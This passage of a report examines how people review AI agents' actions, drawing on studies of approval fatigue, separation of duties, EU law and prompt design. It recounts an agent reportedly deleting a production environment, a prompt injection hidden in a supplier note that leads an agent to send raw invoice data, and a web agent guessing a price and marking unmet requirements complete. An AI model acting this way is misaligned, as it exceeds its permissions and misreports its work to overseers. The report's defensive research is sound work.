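Yan's participants also had good reason to expect overreach. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so anyone who read the prompts soon came across one. The questions before the task had also described an assistant that bought things, deleted records and read messages without being asked. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session and had no warning of it.

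One difference has the opposite effect. Yan's study measured overreach, which isn't always harmful, and some participants may have been glad of the travel insurance. Almost everyone approved the call to the airport. Excluding that call, people who decided on every action blocked 68% of the overreach, which widens the gap with Anthropic's result.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. At the invented retailer, review prevented about 10% of the harm with a 13.6% catch rate. If the catch rate were 59.6% and the other probabilities stayed the same, review would prevent about 46%, or nine of the 20 wrong refunds a day. The refund clerk resembles Yan's participants in having review as a main job, but is closer to Anthropic's testers in having hundreds of refunds to get through, only 2% of them wrong. The retailer therefore can't assume that either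 rate applies to its own clerks, and would have to measure theirs with planted errors.

### Habituation and automation bias

Psychologists have several explanations for why people miss a machine's mistakes. One is habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they meet it. Habituation to permission prompts leads to approval fatigue. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits this explanation, but habituation within a session can't explain why 83% of the commands got through at the start. Testers may have brought the habit from everyday use of similar software.

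Inattention can also be a deliberate choice. Carefully reading 100 harmless prompts a day, at ten seconds each, takes a developer about 17 minutes and usually changes nothing. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in which regular users of AI described checking less when time was short, when the stakes were low, or when the system had been right several times. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Checking less is sensible as long as the stakes really are low, but the prompt for a harmful command may look just like the harmless ones before it.

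Automation bias is a tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Unlike habituation, it can affect someone who is paying attention, even on the first prompt. After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. Although the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality, participants resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

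The participants were reviewing finished code, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they would answer permission prompts. The study does show that a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign of whether the review worked. Time spent was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of that difference is the time it takes to fix a defect after finding it.

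Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one in which the agent's code had openly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, and the 11 tasks came from just six people. If the effect is real, occasional visible failures will not keep reviewers alert for long.

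### The irony of automation and the loss of skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation, which Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents. The more a system can do by itself, the less its operator practises the task and follows what is happening, so the operator is less prepared when the system fails. The remaining failures also tend to be unusual ones, which require the most skill.

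A better agent can still reduce the number of harmful actions that get through, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the retailer improves its agent so that it proposes two wrong refunds a day instead of 20, and the clerk's catch rate falls from 50% to 5% because the clerk almost never sees a mistake. The number of wrong refunds that get through still drops from ten a day to about two. But the clerk now stops almost none of them, and a retailer that still assumed a 50% catch rate would overestimate this safeguard. The clerk would also be unlikely to notice if the agent later developed a new fault.

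There is little direct evidence on whether people lose skill through using AI agents. The best-known measurements come from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, notes that the study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in the mix of patients or the season might explain some of the fall.

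A later study from Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the inexperienced doctors' rates before AI and after its removal.

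The two studies used different measures, and the Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is imprecise enough to be compatible with a moderate loss, so the results don't clearly contradict each other. They leave it uncertain whether a few months with AI makes experts worse. Both studies also measured how well doctors do the task alone, not how well they catch the AI's mistakes.

Skill seems to help people catch mistakes. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If long use of agents eroded programming skill, people would probably review agents' work less well, and their familiarity with agents might not make up for it.

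### The case that oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues draw on these findings to argue that someone has to follow an agent while it works, because companies can't test every sequence of actions it might take and reading only its final output misses errors. They say that person needs attention, an understanding of the situation and skill in the task, but that long use of automated systems weakens all three.

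Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewer fatigue could make harmful actions harder to catch over time, though they have no measurements of this effect. Developers often use people's approvals as a signal of success when they train or evaluate agents. Tired reviewers tend to approve anything that reads smoothly, so if developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next reviewer will then find it even harder to notice a problem.

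One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a plan. The finding that experience with agents did not help programmers catch silent defects slightly supports their reply. They also consider the objection that clearer explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that such tools are necessary, but argue that a tired person may not read an explanation, or may trust the agent more because it provides one.

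Their position paper has no experiments of its own, and its weakest claim is that reviewing makes people permanently worse at it. There is strong evidence that people review badly, but the colonoscopy studies show that the evidence for lasting damage is much weaker. A company has reason to act in either case, but a tired reviewer needs a break, while one who has lost the skill needs practice.

They propose six kinds of remedy. Strategic friction makes reviewers think before they approve, for example by having them record their own decision before they see the agent's. Decision design limits and groups the actions that need approval. Behavioural monitoring checks how well people review by planting errors or recording how long they take. Training includes regular practice at the task without AI. Workload measures include breaks and rotation between tasks. Role design assigns reviews to people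 who don't benefit from an approval, and removes targets that reward speed.

Researchers have tested some of the ideas in decision design on agents, with mixed results. Yan's standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but people blocked less overreach and did not reliably save time. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that offers narrower permissions, such as allowing email only to addresses at one company. Participants chose these narrower permissions in 46.3% of cases, 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. This shows that people will set limits if the software makes it easy, but not that they catch more harmful actions. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest automated checks as a supplement to human review, but in Anthropic's experiment the automated reviewer did far better than the testers.

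For monitoring, Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can reveal a weak review, but it doesn't show that reviewers improve when told what they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues came closer to testing this. After the first three tasks, they showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects that participants resolved rose from 28% to 51%. But every participant got this feedback, so practice might explain the improvement just as well.

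General warnings look less promising as a form of training. In a survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review. Among those who knew of none, 43% did. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Knowing about such problems clearly wasn't enough to make developers careful, though it probably didn't make them less careful.

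None of these studies tested breaks, rotation, practice without AI or changes to the reviewer's role. Breaks would be among the easiest to test, because a company could randomly plant a harmless copy of a dangerous command just before or just after a reviewer's break and compare how often people refuse it.

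## Who should review, and what authority do they need?

A company can ask at least five kinds of reviewer to decide on an agent's actions: the user who gave the task, an independent colleague, a domain specialist, an on-call operator, or two people together. These reviewers have different knowledge and incentives, so they tend to miss different errors.

### The candidates

The user who gave the task knows best what the agent was supposed to do. If a developer asks an agent to delete old test files, perhaps only that developer knows which ones still matter. But the user wants the task finished, and each action they refuse to approve delays their own work. They are also likely to miss harm to people and systems they don't deal with, and mistakes in their own instructions. If a manager requests a refund but gives the agent the wrong order number, the refund will match the request, so the manager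 may not notice the mistake.

An independent colleague has no stake in the task and may question things the user takes for granted. But the colleague knows less about what the user wanted and probably gets more credit for their own work than for reviewing someone else's. They may also be reluctant to delay someone they work with every day. They are likely to miss a well-made change that does the wrong thing, as well as mistakes that follow from a false belief the whole team shares.

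A domain specialist can recognise errors that other people would miss. Buteau, in a blog series on managing AI agents, suggests that finance staff review credits, lawyers review legal risk and engineers review the impact on live systems. Specialists have good reason to prevent harm in their own field, and some will refuse too much. They may also miss problems outside their field. A finance clerk checking the amount of a refund could fail to notice that the agent's message to the customer contains someone else's address.

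An on-call operator is an engineer who responds to alarms. Operators know which systems are running and how to stop them, so they are well suited to halt an agent that is doing visible damage. They mainly want to restore service quickly. They are a poor choice for approving refunds, because a wrong refund sets off no alarm and they may not know the returns policy.

Two reviewers can catch more harmful actions than one reviewer can. If each catches 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, and their misses are independent, the pair catches about 25% (1 − 0.864²). Real pairs probably gain less, because some errors are hard for everyone and the second person may make less effort, as in Cymek's inspection experiment. A pair with different knowledge, such as the user and a specialist, should gain more than two reviewers with the same training.

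Buteau also separates review from escalation, which passes a decision to someone with more context or authority. A reviewer shouldn't have to approve a decision that isn't theirs to make. At the invented retailer, a clerk could approve a refund that follows the returns policy, but a manager would decide whether to make an exception.

### Authority to stop the agent

A clerk who reviews an agent's refunds but can only refuse them one at a time has too little authority. If the agent has misread the returns policy, it may repeat the mistake in the next 50 refunds, and the clerk would have to catch every one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, recommends that reviewers have the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools, roll back staged actions or force a return to manual work.

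Reviewers with formal authority may still be unable to use it. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises a case from the EU institutions' data protection supervisor in which advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications, but excessive workloads, too little training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often kept them from doing so effectively.

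In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth, who writes about behavioural science, argues that people who feel they have lost control over outcomes become less motivated and feel less responsible. If so, a clerk whose manager routinely reverses their refusals will probably stop looking for reasons to refuse.

### Separation of duties

Accountants have long kept the person who requests a payment from approving it, a rule called separation of duties. A fraudster then needs an accomplice, and an honest mistake has to get past a second person. The retailer applies the rule to customers, who can ask for refunds but can't approve them. A developer who supervises their own coding agent usually both requests the work and approves it.

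Software can enforce the rule by making four checks before it accepts an approval:

- **Identity.** The approver has signed in to their own account, and the agent cannot use that account. An agent that controls the user's browser could otherwise click "approve" itself.
- **Role.** The approver currently holds the role that this type of action requires.
- **Independence.** The approver is not the person who gave the agent the task.
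- **Absence.** If the reviewer is away, the software sends the request to a named deputy, who has to pass the same checks.

A check that the reviewer is independent is easy to get wrong. Ordinary code review software compares the approver with the author of the change. If an agent works under its own account, the software treats the agent as the author and the person who gave it the task as an independent reviewer.

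GitHub, which hosts software projects, has a rule that closes this gap for its coding agent, Copilot. The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project's code. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, approval by the person who asked Copilot for the pull request doesn't count towards the required number, and someone else must approve it before it can merge. The rule has no effect in projects that don't require approvals.

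By default, GitHub doesn't run automated workflows on Copilot's changes until a person clicks a button, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that waiting for the click slows down testing, so administrators can also turn this requirement off.

Since September 2026, administrators have also been able to count Copilot's approval towards the number a pull request needs, so a rule requiring one approval no longer guarantees that a person gave it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes this option, which is off by default and which administrators can limit to certain files. A team might allow Copilot to approve changes to documentation but not to payment code. The announcement doesn't specify whether Copilot can approve pull requests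 that its own coding agent wrote.

Separation of duties has limits even when the software enforces it perfectly. Two colleagues can approve each other's requests without reading them, and a business with one employee has no second person to approve requests. That business could instead cap what the agent may spend, or require a one-day wait before approving large actions.

### Amazon and the Kiro outage

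Amazon introduced a second reviewer after an outage in December 2025, but the company and the press disagree about what caused the outage. It affected Cost Explorer in one of the 39 regions of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Customers use the tool to track their AWS spending.

GeekWire summarises the *Financial Times* report that made the incident public. Four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention. According to The Decoder, the newspaper also reported that the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that those engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

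Amazon blamed user error. It said a misconfigured role had given the engineer broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. It also told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default. The company denied that a second incident in the report had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that this incident had occurred elsewhere in Amazon.

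Both explanations can be partly right, since the permissions made the deletion possible and, according to the newspaper, the agent chose to carry it out. Afterwards Amazon added "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems), which suggests that such review had not been mandatory for this kind of access before. If Kiro did ask for authorisation, the person who answered was probably the engineer who had given it the task. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

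A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when several outages hit Amazon's shopping site within a week. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior vice president had emailed plans to require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, described internal documents, obtained by CNBC, with a promise of "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

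Amazon acknowledged that in one of the March incidents an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A colleague who relied on the same wiki might well have approved the change. Catching the error would have taken someone who knew how the system currently worked, and that person need not be the most senior engineer.

### How many reviewers it takes

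Reviewing the retailer's 1,000 daily refunds takes about 33 hours at two minutes each, which is enough time to open a delivery record but not to investigate a dispute. Clerks need breaks and have other work, so the table is based on five hours of review per person per day. It also shows the staffing needed if standing rules settle the routine cases and only 80 refunds a day go to people.

| Refunds reviewed each day | Reviewers per refund | Hours of review | Clerks needed |
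|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 33.3 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 66.7 | 14 |
| 80 | 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 80 | 2 | 5.3 | 2 |

Seven clerks are enough only if nobody is absent. If one is ill, the other six can review only 900 of the 1,000 refunds. If the shop handles refunds seven days a week and each clerk works five, it needs about ten clerks. A retailer that hires only three can still have a human review every refund, but the clerks can spend only 54 seconds on each.

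Even two minutes per refund may be too short. At that pace, a clerk reviews 30 refunds an hour, which Buteau uses as an example of rushed review that may be less safe than a narrow automated rule combined with spot checks. Review also takes a lot of time for each error caught. If 20 refunds a day were wrong, the retailer's clerks would spend about 12 hours for each one they caught at a catch rate of 13.6%, and nearly three hours at 59.6%.

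Without a limit on their workload, reviewers click through decisions faster on busy days. Reid and colleagues propose that organisations set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each risk level and time period. When the load exceeds that limit, the system must slow the work down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

Suppose the retailer caps each clerk at 150 refunds a day, which takes five hours at two minutes each. Seven clerks can review 1,050. If 1,300 refunds arrive after a holiday, the software holds the other 250 overnight. This works for a single busy day, but if 1,300 arrive every day, the queue grows by 250 daily, and the retailer has to hire more clerks or send them fewer refunds to review. Pausing other agents helps only if the same clerks also review those agents' actions.

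Reid and colleagues don't give a number for the limit, but they suggest tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they override the agent and how many planted errors they catch. The catch rate on planted errors is probably the best basis for setting the limit. If clerks catch far fewer planted errors after their hundredth refund, the limit of 150 is too high, even if they clear the queue every day.

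### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act deals with reviewers in two articles, which apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 concerns how the provider, usually the company that develops the system, designs it. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

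- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers (the organisations that use the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act, and keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

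Article 26 of the Act covers overseers' skills. Hallsworth is therefore wrong to claim that the Act doesn't address them, but he is closer to right that it doesn't address whether overseers will have the attention or motivation for the job. Article 14 mentions automation bias, but neither article deals with motivation or limits how many cases one person may review. "Necessary support" could include enough colleagues and time, though the text doesn't define it. Organisations may also do too little to show that they comply. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight and assume that this is enough.

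For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage, Article 14 bars the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

The two-person rule is also weaker than separation of duties. A recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lets the system's operator be one of the two people. An operator who started a search could therefore confirm its result, as long as a second person also confirmed it.

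None of these duties applies yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, and according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review explains. The rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery.

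The retailer's refund agent is probably not high-risk, because the closest entries in the list that Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces concern public benefits and creditworthiness. An agent that decided which customers could buy on credit would probably be high-risk, even with a human reviewer. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to exempt them.

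### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Under data protection law, which already applies, a human reviewer can change a decision's legal category. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A late refund for a kettle probably has no such effect, but closing a customer's account for suspected fraud might. Penalties can be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

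Article 22 applies to decisions that are "solely" automated, but adding a nominal reviewer does not avoid it. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes the warning in EU guidelines that an organisation cannot escape the article "by fabricating human involvement". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), cites the guidelines' criteria: oversight must be more than a token gesture, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and they should consider all the relevant data. A clerk who sees only a name and an amount would not meet the last criterion.

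The UK GDPR now contains a similar test. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The UK regulator, the ICO, interprets the new rules in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Elsewhere, the ICO asks whether a person can really influence the outcome before it takes effect, and has enough power, freedom and skill to change it. A month-end review would fail this test because it comes too late.

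Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, reported older advice from the ICO that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. It also reported that reviewers' decisions might in effect count as solely automated in law if they routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed the cases. A careful clerk would also approve nearly every refund, so the retailer needs evidence of what each clerk checked.

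*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* acknowledges that the meaning of "meaningful" is not fully settled. None of the legal tests requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors, so a reviewer with the right authority and information could presumably satisfy them and still miss most errors.

### Who is responsible for an approved action

When a reviewer approves an action that turns out to be harmful, it is easy to blame the reviewer. Elish (2019), as summarised by Chiodo and colleagues, calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology, so a faulty system can stay in use.

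Chiodo and colleagues apply this to the fatal crash of the Uber test car. The employee behind the wheel was held criminally and civilly liable, and Uber was not. The employee was allegedly looking at a phone, but the software had not been programmed to recognise a jaywalking pedestrian, and the company's safety culture was poor. Chiodo and colleagues call the employee's treatment scapegoating. The employee may have deserved some blame, but punishing only the employee gave Uber less reason to fix its software and safety culture.

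One reply is that somebody has to answer for the harm, and an AI agent can't. Reid and colleagues consider whether companies could evaluate an agent like an apprentice, and argue that the comparison fails because nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable. If a company names no one responsible, each person involved can blame another, and the customer has nobody to complain to.

As the reply says, a company should name someone accountable, but that person doesn't have to be the reviewer. Buteau distinguishes the reviewer who approves an action from the owner who is accountable for the decision rights they actually hold. At the retailer, a clerk could fairly answer for ignoring a delivery record that clearly showed the goods had never come back. A manager would answer for how many refunds each clerk handles and what the clerks can see. In its explanation of the March incident, Amazon divides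 the fault similarly, citing an engineering team's error but also admitting that its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

Chiodo and colleagues describe a trade-off between how involved a person is in an agent's work and how clearly the law can assign responsibility. If a clerk can only approve or refuse a refund, it is easy to establish who made the final decision, even though the clerk had little influence on the refund. If a clerk and an agent settle a complicated claim over 20 exchanges, the clerk has more influence, but it may be impossible to tell whose contribution caused a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues want courts to examine such cases more closely instead of blaming the human by default. The staffing decision would often be easier to trace than the source of a particular mistake. A manager who assigns three clerks to work that needs seven should answer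 for many of the resulting errors, even though a clerk approved each one.

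## What should the reviewer be shown?

A clerk can only judge a refund from what is on the screen, even with enough time and full authority. Early research suggests showing reviewers more than most permission prompts do, as long as the information is organised.

### What a decision needs

To decide on an agent's action, a reviewer needs seven pieces of information:

- **The original request**, in the words of the person who made it, so that the reviewer can compare the action with what that person actually asked for.
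- **The exact action**, including its arguments, which are the inputs to the tool, such as an amount and an account.
- **The predicted effect**, meaning what will be different afterwards.
- **Who or what it affects**, including people outside the company.
- **Whether anyone can undo it**, and until when.
- **The evidence for and against it.**
- **What happens after a refusal**, including whether the agent may try something else.

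A reviewer needs to see more than the type of action. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* would accept or refuse the same kind of permission depending on its scope, the task and the environment. Evidence against the action is probably what approval prompts most often omit. BCG, a consulting firm, says that few systems present any. Its example is software that marks a permit application as complete because all the documents are there, when it should also report that one of them may be unfinished. This is advice rather than an experimental result.

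In the invented retailer's case, suppose a customer ordered two kettles at $45 each and one arrived cracked. The agent proposes to refund the whole order. A poor prompt would show the clerk only the tool call:

> `issue_refund(order="48213", amount=90.00, to="original_card")` — Allow / Deny

Everything in this prompt is accurate, and $90 is what the customer paid. To find the mistake, the clerk would have to look up the order and the customer's email. A good prompt for the same call would put them side by side:

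| Item | What the clerk sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "One of the two kettles I ordered arrived cracked." | Customer's email |
| Action | Refund $90.00 to the card used for order 48213 | Tool call |
| Effect | The customer gets back the price of both kettles ($45 each) | Order database |
| Affected | One customer | Order database |
| Undo | The clerk can cancel until 5 pm today. After that, the retailer has to ask the customer for the money | Payment system |
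| Evidence for | The customer's photo; delivery two days ago | Email, delivery record |
| Evidence against | The refund covers the whole order; the warehouse has no record of a return | Order and warehouse databases |
| If refused | No money moves, a manager takes over the case, and the agent can't propose another refund for this order | Standing rule |

The clerk could then approve the refund, refuse it or change the amount to $45. The last line matters because a clerk who thinks a refusal leaves the customer with nothing may approve a doubtful refund out of kindness. The tool call is the only text in this prompt that comes from the agent.

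### Bare commands and their effects

The retailer's software can easily work out what a refund will do, because the call has only three arguments. The effects of a coding agent's commands are much harder to work out. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The commands' only effect was to change "hello" to "replaced" in that file, and a preview could have shown just that change.

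Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain any code. A command that builds a project may also run a malicious third-party component that reads the user's private login key.

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. In 158, the agent had done confirmed harm, and the rest described attacks or weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 reports the agent's actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had turned prompts off, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative. Six reports had both problems.

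A better prompt would have directly helped in only 31 reports, about 11% of the total, because it can't help when no prompt appears. Zhong and colleagues think the two problems are linked, because frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to approve everything. That is plausible, but we can't tell from public reports how often it happens. The reports also come from people who noticed a problem and wrote about it, so the shares may be quite different across all use of agents. Faults in the model contributed to the problems in 168 reports and faults in the harness to those in 218, both more than faults in user review.

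Software can't reliably predict a command's effect from its text. Many different commands delete a file, and the same command can do different things on different computers. Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files) that lets a command run and then shows what it did. It has three main mechanisms:

- **Staging** puts the agent's changes in a holding area. The agent sees the changed files, but the user's real files stay as they were. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, modified, renamed or deleted, and accepts or rejects the changes.
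- **Snapshots** record the state after each command, so the agent can see what the command changed and go back if something looks wrong.
- **Progressive permission** covers effects that nobody can undo, such as reading a secret. When a program tries to open a protected file, the system holds the attempt and asks the user about that file.

With the malicious component, a user who sees an ordinary prompt has to decide whether to run a build command, and the natural answer is yes. With YoloFS, the user decides whether the program may read their private key, which far more people could judge correctly.

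The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command had a hidden destructive side effect. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks and accepted the changes in the other three. In one of those three, a deployment script had deleted the source code folder, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. On 112 routine file tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without. It needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without.

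These tests show that people would have fewer questions to answer, but not that they would answer them better, because a program stood in for the user. In the three tasks that the agent got wrong, catching the mistake depends on someone noticing a deleted folder or an overwritten settings file in the final list. That is easy in the test projects, which had 10 to 41 lines of code, but could be hard in a list of 400 changed files. YoloFS also covers only files, so it can't stage a payment or an email that has already left the computer, though a retailer could get a similar benefit by holding refunds in a queue.

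### More information or less

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of what a prompt should show the reviewer. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer can see the problem only by knowing both what the user asked for and how the agent made the file.

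The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the prompt, 20 to each. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
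| The arguments, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, reorganised around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version, the statement for the invoice scenario was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and the agent was about to send it to the auditor. It included no verdict, so the reviewer still had to compare the effect with the instructions. Each statement also linked to the events behind it.

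Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the further gain from organising it is less certain. People approved 29 of 120 forbidden actions with the statement and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment, approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved seven of 30 forbidden actions with either version. Hossain and colleagues gave participants statements that were always correct, whereas in practice software has to work out the effects of an action by itself. When the researchers tested that software, it missed about 13 of 120 violations, and a real reviewer would have had no warning of those.

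A fuller prompt also slows reviewers down and may lead them to refuse more good requests. Going from the short description to the statement added about 17 seconds to a decision. For the retailer's 1,000 refunds a day, that is nearly five extra hours, or roughly one more clerk. If the experiment's approval rates carried over, the clerks would stop 15 of the 20 wrong refunds instead of nine, but they would also refuse about 139 good refunds instead of 82. The real increase in good refunds refused is probably much smaller. People who see a bad request every other time are likely to refuse more readily than clerks who see one in 50, and the fall in legitimate approvals, from 110 of 120 to 103, could be due to chance. Still, a retailer that changes its prompts should count the good refunds its clerks refuse as well as the wrong ones they catch.

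A log can also become too long to use. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of the web agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants saw every step the agent took, with screenshots and summaries, and many found this wordy and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and guessed it, and only three of those participants noticed.

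For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows mostly process. But each display came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The checklist also took the longest, almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others.

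The third study combined the checklist with the full log and linked the two. Participants who found an error took about 230 seconds, down from 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy was 77% compared with 73%, which is not a meaningful difference with so few people. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The green ticks on the checklist may be partly to blame, because the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's record showed it as completed, even if that was untrue.

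Better organisation does seem to help when the reader has all the evidence. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Nguyen (2025) had 125 people check a language model's solutions to maths problems. They detected 73.5% of errors when the solutions were shown as ordinary step-by-step text, and 80.6% to 85.6% with three interactive displays. But a maths solution contains everything needed to check it, whereas an agent's record may lack relevant information that the agent never found, such as a price.

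Reviewers can also struggle to follow an agent live. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people overseeing agents that operate websites, using a screen split between the agent's written plan and its live actions. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. A prompt that holds an action until the reviewer responds avoids this, because the agent changes nothing while the reviewer reads.

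The evidence suggests showing the reviewer a short prompt, with each line linked to the record behind it. The full log should be one click away, but few people will find an error by reading it from the beginning.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

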